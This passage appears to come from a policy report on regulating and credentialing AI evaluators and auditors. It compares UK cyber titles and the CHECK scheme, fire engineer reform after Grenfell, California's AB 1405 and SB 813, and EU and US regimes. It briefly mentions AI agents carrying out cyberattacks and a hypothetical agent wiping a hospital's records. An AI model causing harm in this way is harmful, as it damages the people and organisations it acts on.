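Using a lottery to decide when members start the quarterly questions would be fairer and more informative than exempting well-known evaluators to attract them. ABIM's exemption gave researchers a useful comparison, but Teirstein complains that exempt doctors in senior hospital posts often push younger colleagues to accept a burden they never had themselves. The body could randomly choose half its members to start in the first year and the rest in the second. At the end of the first year, it could give everyone a test environment with a hidden fault.

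## British cyber security and fire engineering: voluntary titles and later requirements

Hospitals and insurers made board certification hard for American doctors to avoid. In Britain, a government agency has done much the same with a title for cyber security testers, and fire engineers are waiting for a law that will make registration compulsory. The UK government used the UK Cyber Security Council, which awards the cyber title, as the example of a profession in its AI assurance roadmap.

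### The UK Cyber Security Council

Britain had many cyber security certificates and degrees before the Council existed, but respondents to a 2018 government consultation complained that there was no agreed way to compare them, which made recruitment difficult. Almost 70% thought a council was a suitable solution, but 41% doubted that it could operate without government funding by 2021, according to the *Government Response to Consultation on Developing the Cyber Security Profession* (2018).

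A consortium led by the Institution of Engineering and Technology formed the Council, which opened in May 2021 with government funding for its first four years. It received a royal charter in early 2022, which allows it to award chartered status. It divided the field into 16 specialisms, such as risk management and security architecture, and planned titles in each at associate, principal and chartered levels. Security testers can now also hold a practitioner title.

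Assessors use the Council's Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment as a common framework for judging candidates' skills. Respondents to a later consultation pointed out that some very experienced people hold no certificates, so the government wanted the assessment to take experience into account. Candidates apply through bodies that the Council licenses, including BCS, which now leads the AI assurance consortium. The Cyber Scheme, an examination body for security testers, lists an application fee of £775 plus VAT in *Professional Registration* and tells candidates to prepare examples from their recent work. The process resembles the one for IST's register of AI practitioners but costs candidates much more.

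Over 100 people held a title at one of the three levels after the first pilots, according to National Technology News' *Cyber Security Council welcomes first cohort of chartered professionals*. That count dates from before security testers needed a title for some government work, so it is at best a rough guide to voluntary demand.

In 2022, the Council also began running an older government certification scheme for cyber professionals, which belonged to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC closed the scheme to new applicants in 2023, and the last certificates expire on 31 December 2026, according to Assured (2023).

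### The 2022 consultation

In January 2022 the government asked whether it should regulate cyber security by law. The options included protecting job titles and allowing only qualified people to carry out certain activities. Individuals and organisations tended to take opposite sides, as the UK government's *Embedding standards and pathways across the cyber profession by 2025* (2022) shows:

| Proposal | Individuals against | Organisations in favour |
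|---|---|---|
| Government intervention to support the market in setting standards | 58% | 56% |
| Recognising the Council in law as the standard-setter | 57% | 54% |
| Exploring the regulation of activities in future | 59% | 52% |
| A central register of practitioners | 58% | 57% |

Overall, small majorities opposed all four. But individuals sent about 85% of the responses, so the totals mostly reflect the views of people who might have had to pass an assessment.

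Apart from their own interests, respondents worried that the Council was too new, that rules would not keep up with the technology, and that regulation would worsen a staff shortage. When the government asked whether they agreed that protecting titles would *not* significantly worsen the shortage, 67% disagreed. Some may have misread the double negative, but 58% of organisations, which were generally keener on regulation, also disagreed.

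The answers also suggested that demand for a purely voluntary title would be modest. Only 34% of organisations said they would prioritise recruits with a job title the Council recognised, and 40% said they would not. Of those answering as employees, 36% would work towards such a title, 37% would not and the rest didn't know. Only 26% of employers would offer a higher wage to someone with a regulated title, and 55% would not.

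In June 2022 the government decided not to regulate titles or activities. It said it might reconsider if too few people adopted the Council's standards, but it did not say how many would be enough. The AI assurance roadmap has the same weakness because it also sets no threshold.

The government chose instead to use its influence as an employer, customer and source of guidance. It expected organisations with legal duties on cyber security to employ people who met the Council's standards, and wanted regulators to treat those standards as one test of compliance. According to ISACA, it later committed to matching its own career framework for security staff to the Council's titles.

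### From the buyer to the tester

The title gained most of its practical importance through CHECK, an NCSC scheme for penetration tests, in which a team, with the owner's permission, attacks a computer system to find its weaknesses. According to *NCSC (CHECK)*, by CREST, a membership body for security companies, CHECK firms test systems in the public sector and critical national infrastructure.

CHECK team leaders had always needed to pass an examination, which CREST and The Cyber Scheme provided. In November 2024 the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced this requirement with the Council's titles. Team leaders had until 31 March 2025 to obtain at least the Principal title in security testing. Other team members need the Practitioner title.

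Suppose a government department wants a CHECK test of its payroll system. It hires a firm in the scheme, which has signed an agreement with the NCSC to follow the standard and so can assign only registered team leaders and members. To register, they need a title, and to get one they must satisfy a body that the Council licenses. The department's request for a CHECK test therefore determines which credential each tester must hold, even if the department has never heard of the Council.

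This makes the title a contract condition. Someone without it can still legally test a retailer's website. But The Cyber Scheme says a firm needs at least one qualified team leader to do CHECK work, which gives employers a reason to help staff qualify. The American licensing examination for software engineers never had that kind of demand from employers.

The new rule may not have much changed who does the testing. Testers with a current CHECK qualification only had to complete an application form and attend a remote interview, according to The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*. The Cyber Scheme still requires its team leader examination before someone can apply for the Principal title. The Council's title adopted an existing CHECK requirement and added a review of the tester's experience.

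AI assurance has no equivalent of CHECK for a new title to take over, so the government would first have to create a scheme that buyers wanted to use. The roadmap briefly describes the Council's standard and specialisms but leaves out CHECK's part in its history.

A second NCSC scheme, for cyber resilience audits, may be closer to AI auditing. Its *CRA Scheme Standard* requires a firm's head consultant to be chartered in the Council's audit and assurance specialism. A similar rule for AI would let a firm qualify with one senior auditor while the rest of its staff gained experience.

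### What CHECK requires during a test

CHECK also regulates how firms carry out their work, and several of its rules would suit AI evaluators. For example, a CHECK firm and its customer must agree on a realistic amount of time for a thorough test. Irregular, whose AI tests reached real companies in 2026, said it typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

If a customer asks for a test that the firm knows is unsuitable, the firm must explain why and suggest an alternative. If the customer insists, the report must record both the advice and the customer's decision. The report must also list any customer restrictions that affected the testing. Joan, the AI evaluator from earlier sections, could use a rule like this when a developer gives her only partial access to a model. She wouldn't have to refuse the job or accuse anyone of hiding something, because every report would list such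 limits.

Each test has a named team leader, who is responsible for the team's behaviour and advice and signs off the report. The leader doesn't have to be an expert in everything, since the firm must supply a team with the right mix of skills for the system. The same arrangement would help in AI assurance, where practitioners in *Going pro?* said that no single person is likely to have all the skills needed. A client would know that somebody qualified was responsible for combining the specialists' work.

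Customers still choose and pay the firms, but the firms must send the NCSC their reports on systems classified below SECRET, and the NCSC checks a random sample of their work, according to its *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* (2024). For more sensitive systems, the customer keeps the report and must show it to the NCSC on request.

Random checks can make up for a weak penalty. In the earlier example, expulsion had to cost Joan more than £400,000 to deter her, because only one case in twenty led to expulsion. If checks raised that chance to one in four, any loss above £80,000 would deter her.

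But a reviewer who sees only the report will mostly find faults such as vague findings or missing sections, and may see no sign that a test was omitted. CHECK firms must also delete their test data, or move it to a secure internal archive, after the customer confirms receipt of the report. This makes sense when the data could help an attacker. To catch omissions, an AI scheme would have to require firms to archive the raw records and let an inspector see them.

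The NCSC shares the results of its quality checks only with the firm concerned, so outsiders can't tell whether the work improved after the titles became compulsory. To find out, the NCSC could remove the dates and names from a sample of reports written before and after March 2025 and ask experienced testers to mark them. Other changes over the same period could also have affected the quality of the reports, but the comparison would still be better evidence than any AI credential has.

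### A code without an enforcement mechanism

ISC2, a non-profit membership association for cyber security professionals, launched a Code of Professional Conduct in February 2026. Non-members can also use the code, and almost 1,400 ISC2 members volunteered to help develop it, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber association launches code of conduct for security pros*. One half covers ethics, including confidentiality and public safety, and the other covers professional conduct, including competence and reporting concerns.

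Under the code, members should report security vulnerabilities, poor practice and unethical behaviour that could put people or businesses at risk, and they shouldn't exaggerate their expertise or cheat in examinations. But in IT Brew's *ISC2 debuts code of conduct for cybersecurity profession*, Casey Marks, ISC2's chief operating officer, said that "there is not a specific compliance or enforcement mechanism" and that the members would debate how they wanted to be held accountable. Jonathan Weissman, who teaches cyber security at Rochester Institute of Technology, welcomed the code but wished it included consequences for people who broke it.

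Marks's remark means that the new duties have no specific enforcement procedure, though ISC2 may still be able to discipline members under the older code of ethics that the new code builds on. Research on workplaces has linked better conduct more strongly to enforcing a code than to having one, so the members' debate about penalties probably matters more than the exact wording of the rules.

Consulting so many people should have produced duties that practitioners recognise, but it may also have made penalties harder to agree on. Publishing the uncontroversial part first was a reasonable way to start. The British AI consortium could easily end up doing the same. Publishing a deadline for deciding on enforcement with its code would make that decision harder to put off.

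### Fire engineers before and after Grenfell

Fire engineers work out how a building is likely to behave in a fire and how to keep the people inside safe. For years they have been able to become chartered engineers, but this is voluntary. Before the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had no consistent, formal requirements for practising as a fire engineer. The Fire Engineers Advisory Panel (2025), a group of experts convened by the government, found that eight years after the fire there was still no single recognised way into the profession.

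The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in a block of flats in west London on 14 June 2017. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, criticised a wide range of institutions and companies, and fire engineering was only one part of the failure (Bevan Brittan, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 report*, 2025). But the inquiry found the fire engineer on the tower's refurbishment partly responsible for the building's dangerous condition (Sood and Lewis, *Grenfell Phase 2 Report*, 2024).

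The Panel says that fire engineers vary widely in their qualifications and skills, and sometimes fail to apply engineering principles properly to real buildings. It also says that the profession defines and monitors ethical standards inconsistently, and that other people on a project often misunderstand or undervalue the fire engineer's work, so even good advice may have little influence.

A voluntary title can help a careful client choose an engineer, but it does little for residents if the client is careless or wants to save money. Grenfell is therefore a strong argument for minimum standards. It doesn't show that chartered fire engineers behaved better than others, because neither the Panel nor the government compares the conduct of the two groups.

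The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called for fire engineering to become a regulated profession with protected status. An independent organisation would set membership standards, keep a register and regulate members' conduct. The inquiry also wanted the law to require builders to submit a fire safety strategy by a registered fire engineer when they apply for approval to construct or refurbish any higher-risk building, and again on completion.

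The Panel supports protecting both the title and this central task, so that unqualified people can't do the work under another name. This should also make fire engineers harder to ignore, because a developer would need a strategy from one to get approval for a higher-risk building.

The strategy would have to show how the building should perform during a fire and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind that judgement. It would also explain how the safety systems depend on one another and how vulnerable people will be protected. The fire engineer has to make sure that the architect's and structural engineer's separate decisions add up to a safe building, without taking over their jobs. A law on frontier AI could similarly make one qualified person responsible for combining the results of the hacking tests, the biological tests and the safeguards review in the evaluation report.

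### The promised law

The UK government accepted the inquiry's recommendations on fire engineering in full. In *Next steps on fire engineering profession reform* (December 2025), it promised an act of Parliament to regulate the title and work of fire engineers. A regulator would set standards of competence and ethics, approve training, keep a public register and discipline engineers who break the rules. The government had not yet decided whether the regulator would be a new organisation or part of an existing one, or whether the scheme would cover the whole United Kingdom or only England.

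Every practising fire engineer will have to demonstrate competence, whatever their experience. This is stricter than the Texas licence for software engineers and the recertification rules for American internists, which both made exceptions for people already in practice. Applying the requirement to everyone should avoid the resentment that exemptions cause, but some current engineers may fail or decide to retire, and the Panel already considers the profession too small.

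The government is therefore trying to train more engineers before it restricts the work. By September 2026 it had appointed a Transitional Board to advise on the reform and was offering universities £13 million for teaching, master's students and research, according to the UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). That summary doesn't mention the public consultation on fire engineers that the government promised for 2026. The Scottish Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommendations* (2026) gives 31 December 2029 as the target date for recognising the profession in law.

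Until then, improvement depends largely on the profession itself. Barbara Lane, who helped write the Panel's statement, urged fire engineers to start strengthening their skills and ethics before the law requires it, according to Stantec's *An industry flashpoint*. They have a better reason to do so than most members of a voluntary scheme because they know they will be assessed. The British government could give AI evaluators a similar incentive by announcing a date for compulsory registration well in advance.

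### Contract condition or statute

Requiring a title by contract looks much faster than requiring it by law. CHECK team leaders had less than five months after the revised standard to obtain their new title. The law on fire engineers, if it arrives on schedule, will come more than 12 years after the fire.

That comparison leaves out the years it took to create the cyber titles. More than six years passed between the government's response to its 2018 consultation and the CHECK deadline. The target date for fire engineers is a little over five years after the inquiry's final report. Both routes need an agreed standard and people who can assess candidates against it, and these seem to take several years to develop. Setting the requirement by contract mainly avoids the wait for Parliament. A contract requirement is also easier to correct, and the NCSC reviews the CHECK standard every year.

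The two routes differ more in whom they cover. CHECK's requirement applies when a customer buys a CHECK test, so it doesn't cover testers whose clients never ask for one. The NCSC also warns buyers that it has not assessed any CHECK firm's ability to analyse specialist systems such as operational technology, which controls physical equipment. A power company with a CHECK report may therefore still need another expert for those systems.

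A statute can restrict a task whoever is paying for it. The planned law would bar unregistered people from preparing the required fire safety strategy, even for a client willing to hire them. Its coverage depends on how Parliament defines the task. It will probably start with higher-risk buildings, and the Panel wants the government to consider extending it to other buildings and infrastructure where a fire could kill many people.

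For AI, a government department could easily insist on certified evaluators for the systems it buys. It would have much less influence over the tests a developer runs on a new model before offering it to anyone. Those tests matter most for frontier models, and a law could cover them directly. But if the law took effect before enough evaluators had qualified, developers would have to wait for tests or share a few overworked evaluators. Applying the law first to tests for the most dangerous capabilities would limit that problem.

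The power to remove someone from practice also differs. A CHECK team leader whose reports fall below the standard could lose CHECK status, according to Pen Test Partners' *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*. That would seriously hurt someone who works mainly for the government, but only inconvenience someone whose customers are mostly private companies. If the regulator struck off a fire engineer, that engineer would lose the right to use the title or do the restricted work for anyone, wherever the law applies. The register will be public, so a client could check it before hiring.

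A penalty that severe will need a careful, slow procedure, presumably with a hearing and an appeal. A contract scheme can suspend someone sooner. An AI scheme could use both, quickly suspending an evaluator from government work while a regulator investigates whether they should practise at all.

Either kind of scheme has to be careful about whose complaints it acts on. CHECK firms must collect feedback as evidence that their customers are satisfied, which is sensible when the customer will suffer if the tester misses a weakness. An AI developer may be most satisfied with an evaluator who finds nothing, and may complain about one who delays a launch. The people deciding whether to remove an AI evaluator would need to read her test records before weighing the developer's opinion of her.

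## Laws that say who may audit an AI system

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Neither law requires an individual auditor to pass an examination or hold a certificate.

### Who has to register

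From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered with California's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines such an audit as one of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law.

The registration duty is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an audit of whether a developer follows its own framework would presumably be covered. A test of whether a model can steal data from a database probably would not be, unless it formed part of such an audit. If so, the duty would not have covered the tests that reached real companies in 2026. It also seems to leave out a developer's own evaluators, because the act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses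 a system on behalf of a third party.

An AI auditor can be a person, a partnership or a corporation. A firm that audits Californian developers has to register, but it is less clear whether the individuals who work for it do. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, while other clauses distinguish the registered auditor from the individuals it assigns to the work. The firm's registration probably covers its staff. If so, clients couldn't look up those individuals on the register, and if the state removed a firm for misconduct, its staff could join another registered firm the next day.

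To register, the firm supplies its business name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any relevant certifications or accreditations, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy or reliability of its methods. It may redact trade secrets from the procedure. The firm pays an annual fee, which can't exceed what the scheme costs to run, and reports material changes within 90 days.

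The agency publishes the firm's details with a registration number and a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The firm must print the number on all its advertising for covered audits, but the act doesn't require it to print the notice. Some customers will probably take the number as a sign of approval.

### Whether anyone has to be qualified

The firm only has to list any certifications it holds. It can register with none, because the act requires no examination, degree or minimum experience. The act also does not expressly allow the agency to reject a firm that has supplied the information but seems incompetent.

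The act's competence rule requires a registered auditor to ensure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively" have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialist expertise. Joan could therefore be weak on law if a colleague had that expertise. The rule fits the view of practitioners in *Going pro?* that good assurance comes from a team.

The firm makes this judgement itself, and the agency would normally consider it only after a complaint. IST and PECB, by contrast, assess people before admitting them. Checking afterwards is cheaper and keeps out fewer capable newcomers, but it depends on somebody noticing poor work and complaining, which a developer is unlikely to do after a favourable audit.

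The act treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the content of reports if they follow their own profession's rules. Those include the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct and its standards for attestation, which means reporting on somebody else's claims. None of this tests their knowledge of AI, but the code requires professional competence, so an accountant who took on an audit she didn't understand would be breaking it.

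### Independence and the signed report

AB 1405 is much more specific about independence than about skill:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a control that it designed for the developer.
- It can't assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
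- Nobody conducting an audit may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer while it is under way.

An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version lets them start negotiating for one the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes to join the company might be tempted to go easy on it, even if they don't mention the job until they have signed the report.

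The act also lets the developer choose its auditor and pay for the audit. Reasonable compensation doesn't count as a conflict of interest by itself.

The report must cover the audit's scope and results, and suggest remedies for any deficiencies where appropriate. It must also describe what the auditor could not assess and any material gaps in the access or evidence it received, as reports under Britain's CHECK scheme must. The auditor then signs and dates a statement that the audit followed the act. Judging by the experiment with 21 oaths, a more specific statement that the report includes every test would probably do more to discourage omissions. The agency could require one under its power to adopt further professional standards and regulations.

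The completed report goes to the developer, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. But the auditor must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years. If somebody later alleges that Joan left out an unfavourable test, an investigator should be able to compare the report with that evidence.

### Complaints and removal

Anyone can report a registered auditor through the agency's website. The agency may investigate, and for any violation it may remove the auditor from the registry and refer them to the state attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must give written notice and a reasonable chance to correct the violation or contest the decision. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

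Removal would stop a firm from selling covered audits in the state that is home to many of the largest AI developers. For a firm that mainly does these audits, that is a much heavier penalty than losing a voluntary certificate. It might have little effect on a firm that mostly tests models for dangerous capabilities.

The agency must keep misconduct reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards, and share them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it. It is not required to publish complaints. Without them, the register would be far less useful to clients and researchers than FINRA's BrokerCheck database. The agency could at least publish anonymous yearly totals.

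AB 1405 also helps Joan if her manager tells her to drop an unfavourable result. SB 53 gives little protection to staff at outside firms, but the new act bars a registered auditor from retaliating against an employee who reports the firm to the attorney general, the Labor Commissioner or the misconduct website with reasonable cause to believe that it is breaking the act. She would also be in a better position to refuse, because Californian law already protects employees who refuse to break the law, and a misleading covered report could now be illegal as well as unprofessional. A private code can't give her that protection. The act wouldn't help her with work that falls outside its definition of a covered audit.

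### The voluntary tier

SB 813 lets an auditor apply to become an IVO, a designation the agency gives to auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. An auditor can work without the designation, and a developer doesn't have to hire an IVO or undergo any audit to operate in California.

The agency has to write the entry criteria. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists what the agency must consider: whether the applicant can assess risks and justify its methods, has staff with "sufficient technical expertise", manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from that company, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the IVO may still hope to be hired again.

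SB 813 requires applicants to submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. It is stricter than AB 1405 because the agency reviews competence before granting the title. But the agency reviews the organisation, and the act doesn't say how to decide whether the staff have enough expertise. The agency could give each evaluator a practical test, ask for CVs, or accept the applicant's word.

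The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take into account misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. A firm that left a test environment open to the internet could therefore have its designation suspended or ended, even if its report was accurate.

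Working groups that include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies must advise on standards. Each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. If Joan's firm began to earn most of its income from one developer, outsiders might first learn of it from this report.

### What an audit is worth in court

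The main incentive in SB 813 is a one-sentence provision on lawsuits over harm from an AI system. It makes the fact that an audit was performed to a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Suppose an AI agent wipes a hospital's appointment records and the hospital sues the developer. The first draft of the AI bill would have given the developer a complete defence if an approved organisation had certified the model. A later draft would have required the court to presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, the developer can present the audit as evidence, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

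This can still be worth paying for. If the developer estimates a 5% chance of a $100 million lawsuit, and a good audit would cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, the audit saves $500,000 on average (0.05 × 0.10 × $100 million). If the audit would cut the chance of losing by only two percentage points, it saves $100,000, which may be less than it costs. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no court has applied the clause. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm says the clause's exact meaning is unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

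The sentence refers to an audit that was performed but does not specify that the system had to pass. The hospital's lawyer could ask for the report and point to a deficiency that the developer never fixed. A developer that expects this might fix its deficiencies, which would be the best outcome, but it could also look for a lenient auditor or skip the audit.

The clause also doesn't require an IVO to have done the work, so the court may have to judge the auditor as well as the audit. The hospital's lawyer would find an unqualified team easy to challenge. Developers therefore have some reason to choose auditors with credentials that a judge or jury would respect, although the statute doesn't require them. This is a weak form of the fourth degree of compulsion, a legal advantage.

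In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit of this kind against OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. SB 813 does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

### The accelerated timetable

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom brought some of their deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for IVOs, instead of 1 January 2028. The registry must open by 1 December 2027, 13 months earlier than AB 1405 requires. (The summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the registry at different points, but the order itself is clear.)

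The order doesn't change the start date of the ban on unregistered audits, which is still January 2029. For about 13 months before then, registration will be voluntary. The firms that register early may well be the most careful or the most eager for business, so comparing them with the rest would introduce selection bias. A blind comparison of reports from before and after the ban starts, like the one suggested for CHECK, would be more informative.

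The order also set a 16 November deadline for recommendations on stronger measures. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later. It proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings.

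These proposals would make the scheme a legal requirement rather than a legal advantage. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. CalMatters also reports that the advisers want California to consider having the state assign auditors, so that developers no longer choose who tests them. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the pressure can't come from fees alone. An evaluator that relies on a developer for model access also has a reason to keep that developer happy. If the state assigned the work and guaranteed access, it would remove more of that pressure than new funding would.

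Even then, the organisation would hold the licence. None of the reported proposals would license Joan herself or bar her from the work if she falsified a result.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

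### Rules in other places

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, creating a demand for auditors that California's current laws do not. Auditors will have to be ready to do this work before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins.

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits since 2023, but only of automated hiring tools. An employer that uses one must have had it audited for bias within the past year and must publish a summary of the audit. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and can't have a financial interest in either. Anyone else may do the audit, whatever their training. The city can fine the employer, but the law has no penalty for an auditor who does poor work.

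The audit requirement has also been easy to avoid. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. Employers have a lot of discretion to decide whether their tool is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. That discretion also means a profession can't rely on the law to create demand for its work.

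The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on notified bodies, organisations that national authorities designate to check products before they go on sale. Some high-risk systems, including certain biometric ones, must be assessed by a notified body, but providers of many others may assess their own. A notified body must be independent of the provider and have enough staff with knowledge and experience of the relevant kind of AI. An authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and the body can also be fined. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

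The act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. The European Commission can evaluate these models itself or appoint experts to do so. The experts must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of AI providers. This is the only one of these regimes in which a public authority selects individual evaluators, and the authority can judge their records instead of relying on certificates.

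Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also commit to using "adequately qualified" external evaluators for their riskiest models. The code allows exceptions, for example if a developer searches and can't find any. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. The code's examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams include a doctorate, relevant publications or three years of applied experience. The developer first decides whether an evaluator is qualified, but the Commission's AI Office can question its choice.

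The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the loosest arrangement because it is voluntary and a court can't enforce it, although President Trump called it morally binding. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

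The table compares the regimes. A dash marks an unconfirmed point.

| Regime | Is an audit required? | Who may do it? | Is personal competence tested? | What happens after misconduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Registered auditors, from 2029 | No; the firm lists certifications and must assign a competent team | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general; accountants go to their own board |
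| California SB 813 | No | Auditors can apply to become IVOs | Not directly; the agency considers the organisation's expertise | Suspension or loss of designation |
| California's November proposals | Yes | Licensed IVOs | Not directly; the licence depends on the organisation's expertise | Loss of licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | – | – |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, for automated hiring tools | Anyone independent of the employer and vendor | No | Fines for the employer, none for the auditor |
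| EU AI Act, notified bodies | For some high-risk systems | Bodies designated by a national authority | Not directly; the body must show that its staff are competent | Fines, or restriction, suspension or loss of designation |
| EU AI Act, independent experts | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Experts the Commission appoints | Yes, by selection | No specific penalty in the act |
| EU code of practice | Usually, for signatories' riskiest models | "Adequately qualified" external evaluators | The developer judges them against the code | No penalty for the evaluator |
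| White House accord | Promised, but not by law | An external auditor | No legal test | No legal penalty |

### The dispute over California's laws

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed SB 813 in a letter dated 25 August, shortly before the legislature passed the bill. The association said the bill was premature because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside audit or what the audit should cover. It also feared that the state would favour particular methods before anyone knew which were best.

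The same concern led the British government to put off creating a regulated profession, and it is a fair reason to be wary of fixing methods in law. But SB 813 leaves the criteria to an agency that must review them regularly, and it does not require anyone to use an IVO. If California waited until audits were mandatory to work out who was fit to do them, the requirement would take effect before the state had auditors to meet it.

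The alliance's second complaint is harder to answer. SB 813 doesn't require an IVO to have any minimum experience, a record of similar work, recognised accreditation or independently validated methods. A state title can impress customers and courts even when the organisations that hold it vary widely in quality. This complaint is slightly at odds with the first, because if the field is too immature for a state scheme, it would also be hard to define a validated method. But the agency could require experience without defining one. For instance, it could require the person leading an evaluation to have completed several before, and it could read the reports from those evaluations.

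The alliance also worries that California's criteria could diverge from the more than 20 AI standards an international committee has already published. A small evaluation firm might then need separate sets of documents for California, Illinois and Europe, which a large accountancy firm could afford more easily. SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept overlapping audits, but only "to the extent practicable", which the alliance thinks is too weak. The alliance proposes instead that companies run risk management programmes and assess their own impact. This would avoid conflicting audit rules because there would be no outside auditor, but it would leave the assessment to people whose employer wants to release the product.

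The alliance's last objection is to the sentence on lawsuits, because the law doesn't specify who "identifies" a standard and companies may feel obliged to buy an audit in case they are sued. The alliance wanted the law to state that going without an audit can't by itself be used to prove negligence. People who want more audits would see that pressure as the purpose of the clause. But the uncertainty over standards is a fault, and the agency could reduce it by publishing a dated list.

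Supporters see the two laws as a pair. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, called them a "thoughtful and durable framework". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. The final vote in the state senate was 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but by then the bill no longer included the stronger legal protection for developers or a proposed state commission on AI safety. The law does not require developers to do anything, which made a unanimous vote easier to reach.

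Anthropic and OpenAI have both backed outside scrutiny in general. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Both companies also signed the White House accord. Yet OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which opposed SB 813. A trade association doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but a company can support audits and still care a great deal about who sets the terms. The largest developers can also afford audits that would burden a smaller competitor.

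Their support weakens one argument against regulation, that outside evaluators can't work inside a frontier company without endangering its secrets. If two of the leading developers will let evaluators in voluntarily, it is harder to argue that a law requiring their rivals to do the same is impractical.

### How a private credential could come to count

A certificate from a professional body currently carries the least weight under Local Law 144. The city requires only that the auditor be independent, so a certificate matters only if an employer or vendor requires one. Similarly, signatories to the White House accord could agree at any time to hire only auditors with a particular credential, or to drop that condition.

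Under AB 1405, the certificate appears on the public register, where clients can see it. If the agency investigated whether Joan's team was collectively competent, her firm could also offer a credential based on a practical test as evidence, which would be better than its own opinion. The agency can adopt additional professional standards on competence, so without a new law it could require at least one member of each team to hold a recognised credential or show equivalent experience.

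PECB's Lead Auditor certificate would suit this role fairly well, since a covered audit examines controls and processes, as a management-system audit does. For IVOs that test models, the agency would need a credential that requires candidates to run an evaluation.

A professional body's best opportunity under SB 813 comes before May 2027, when the agency has to decide what "sufficient technical expertise" means. The agency must consider existing standards and criteria from other organisations, so the body could propose its own assessment as one way to demonstrate that expertise. The British consortium may be slightly too late, because it is due to produce its skills framework during a first year that runs until June, but it could still contribute to a revision.

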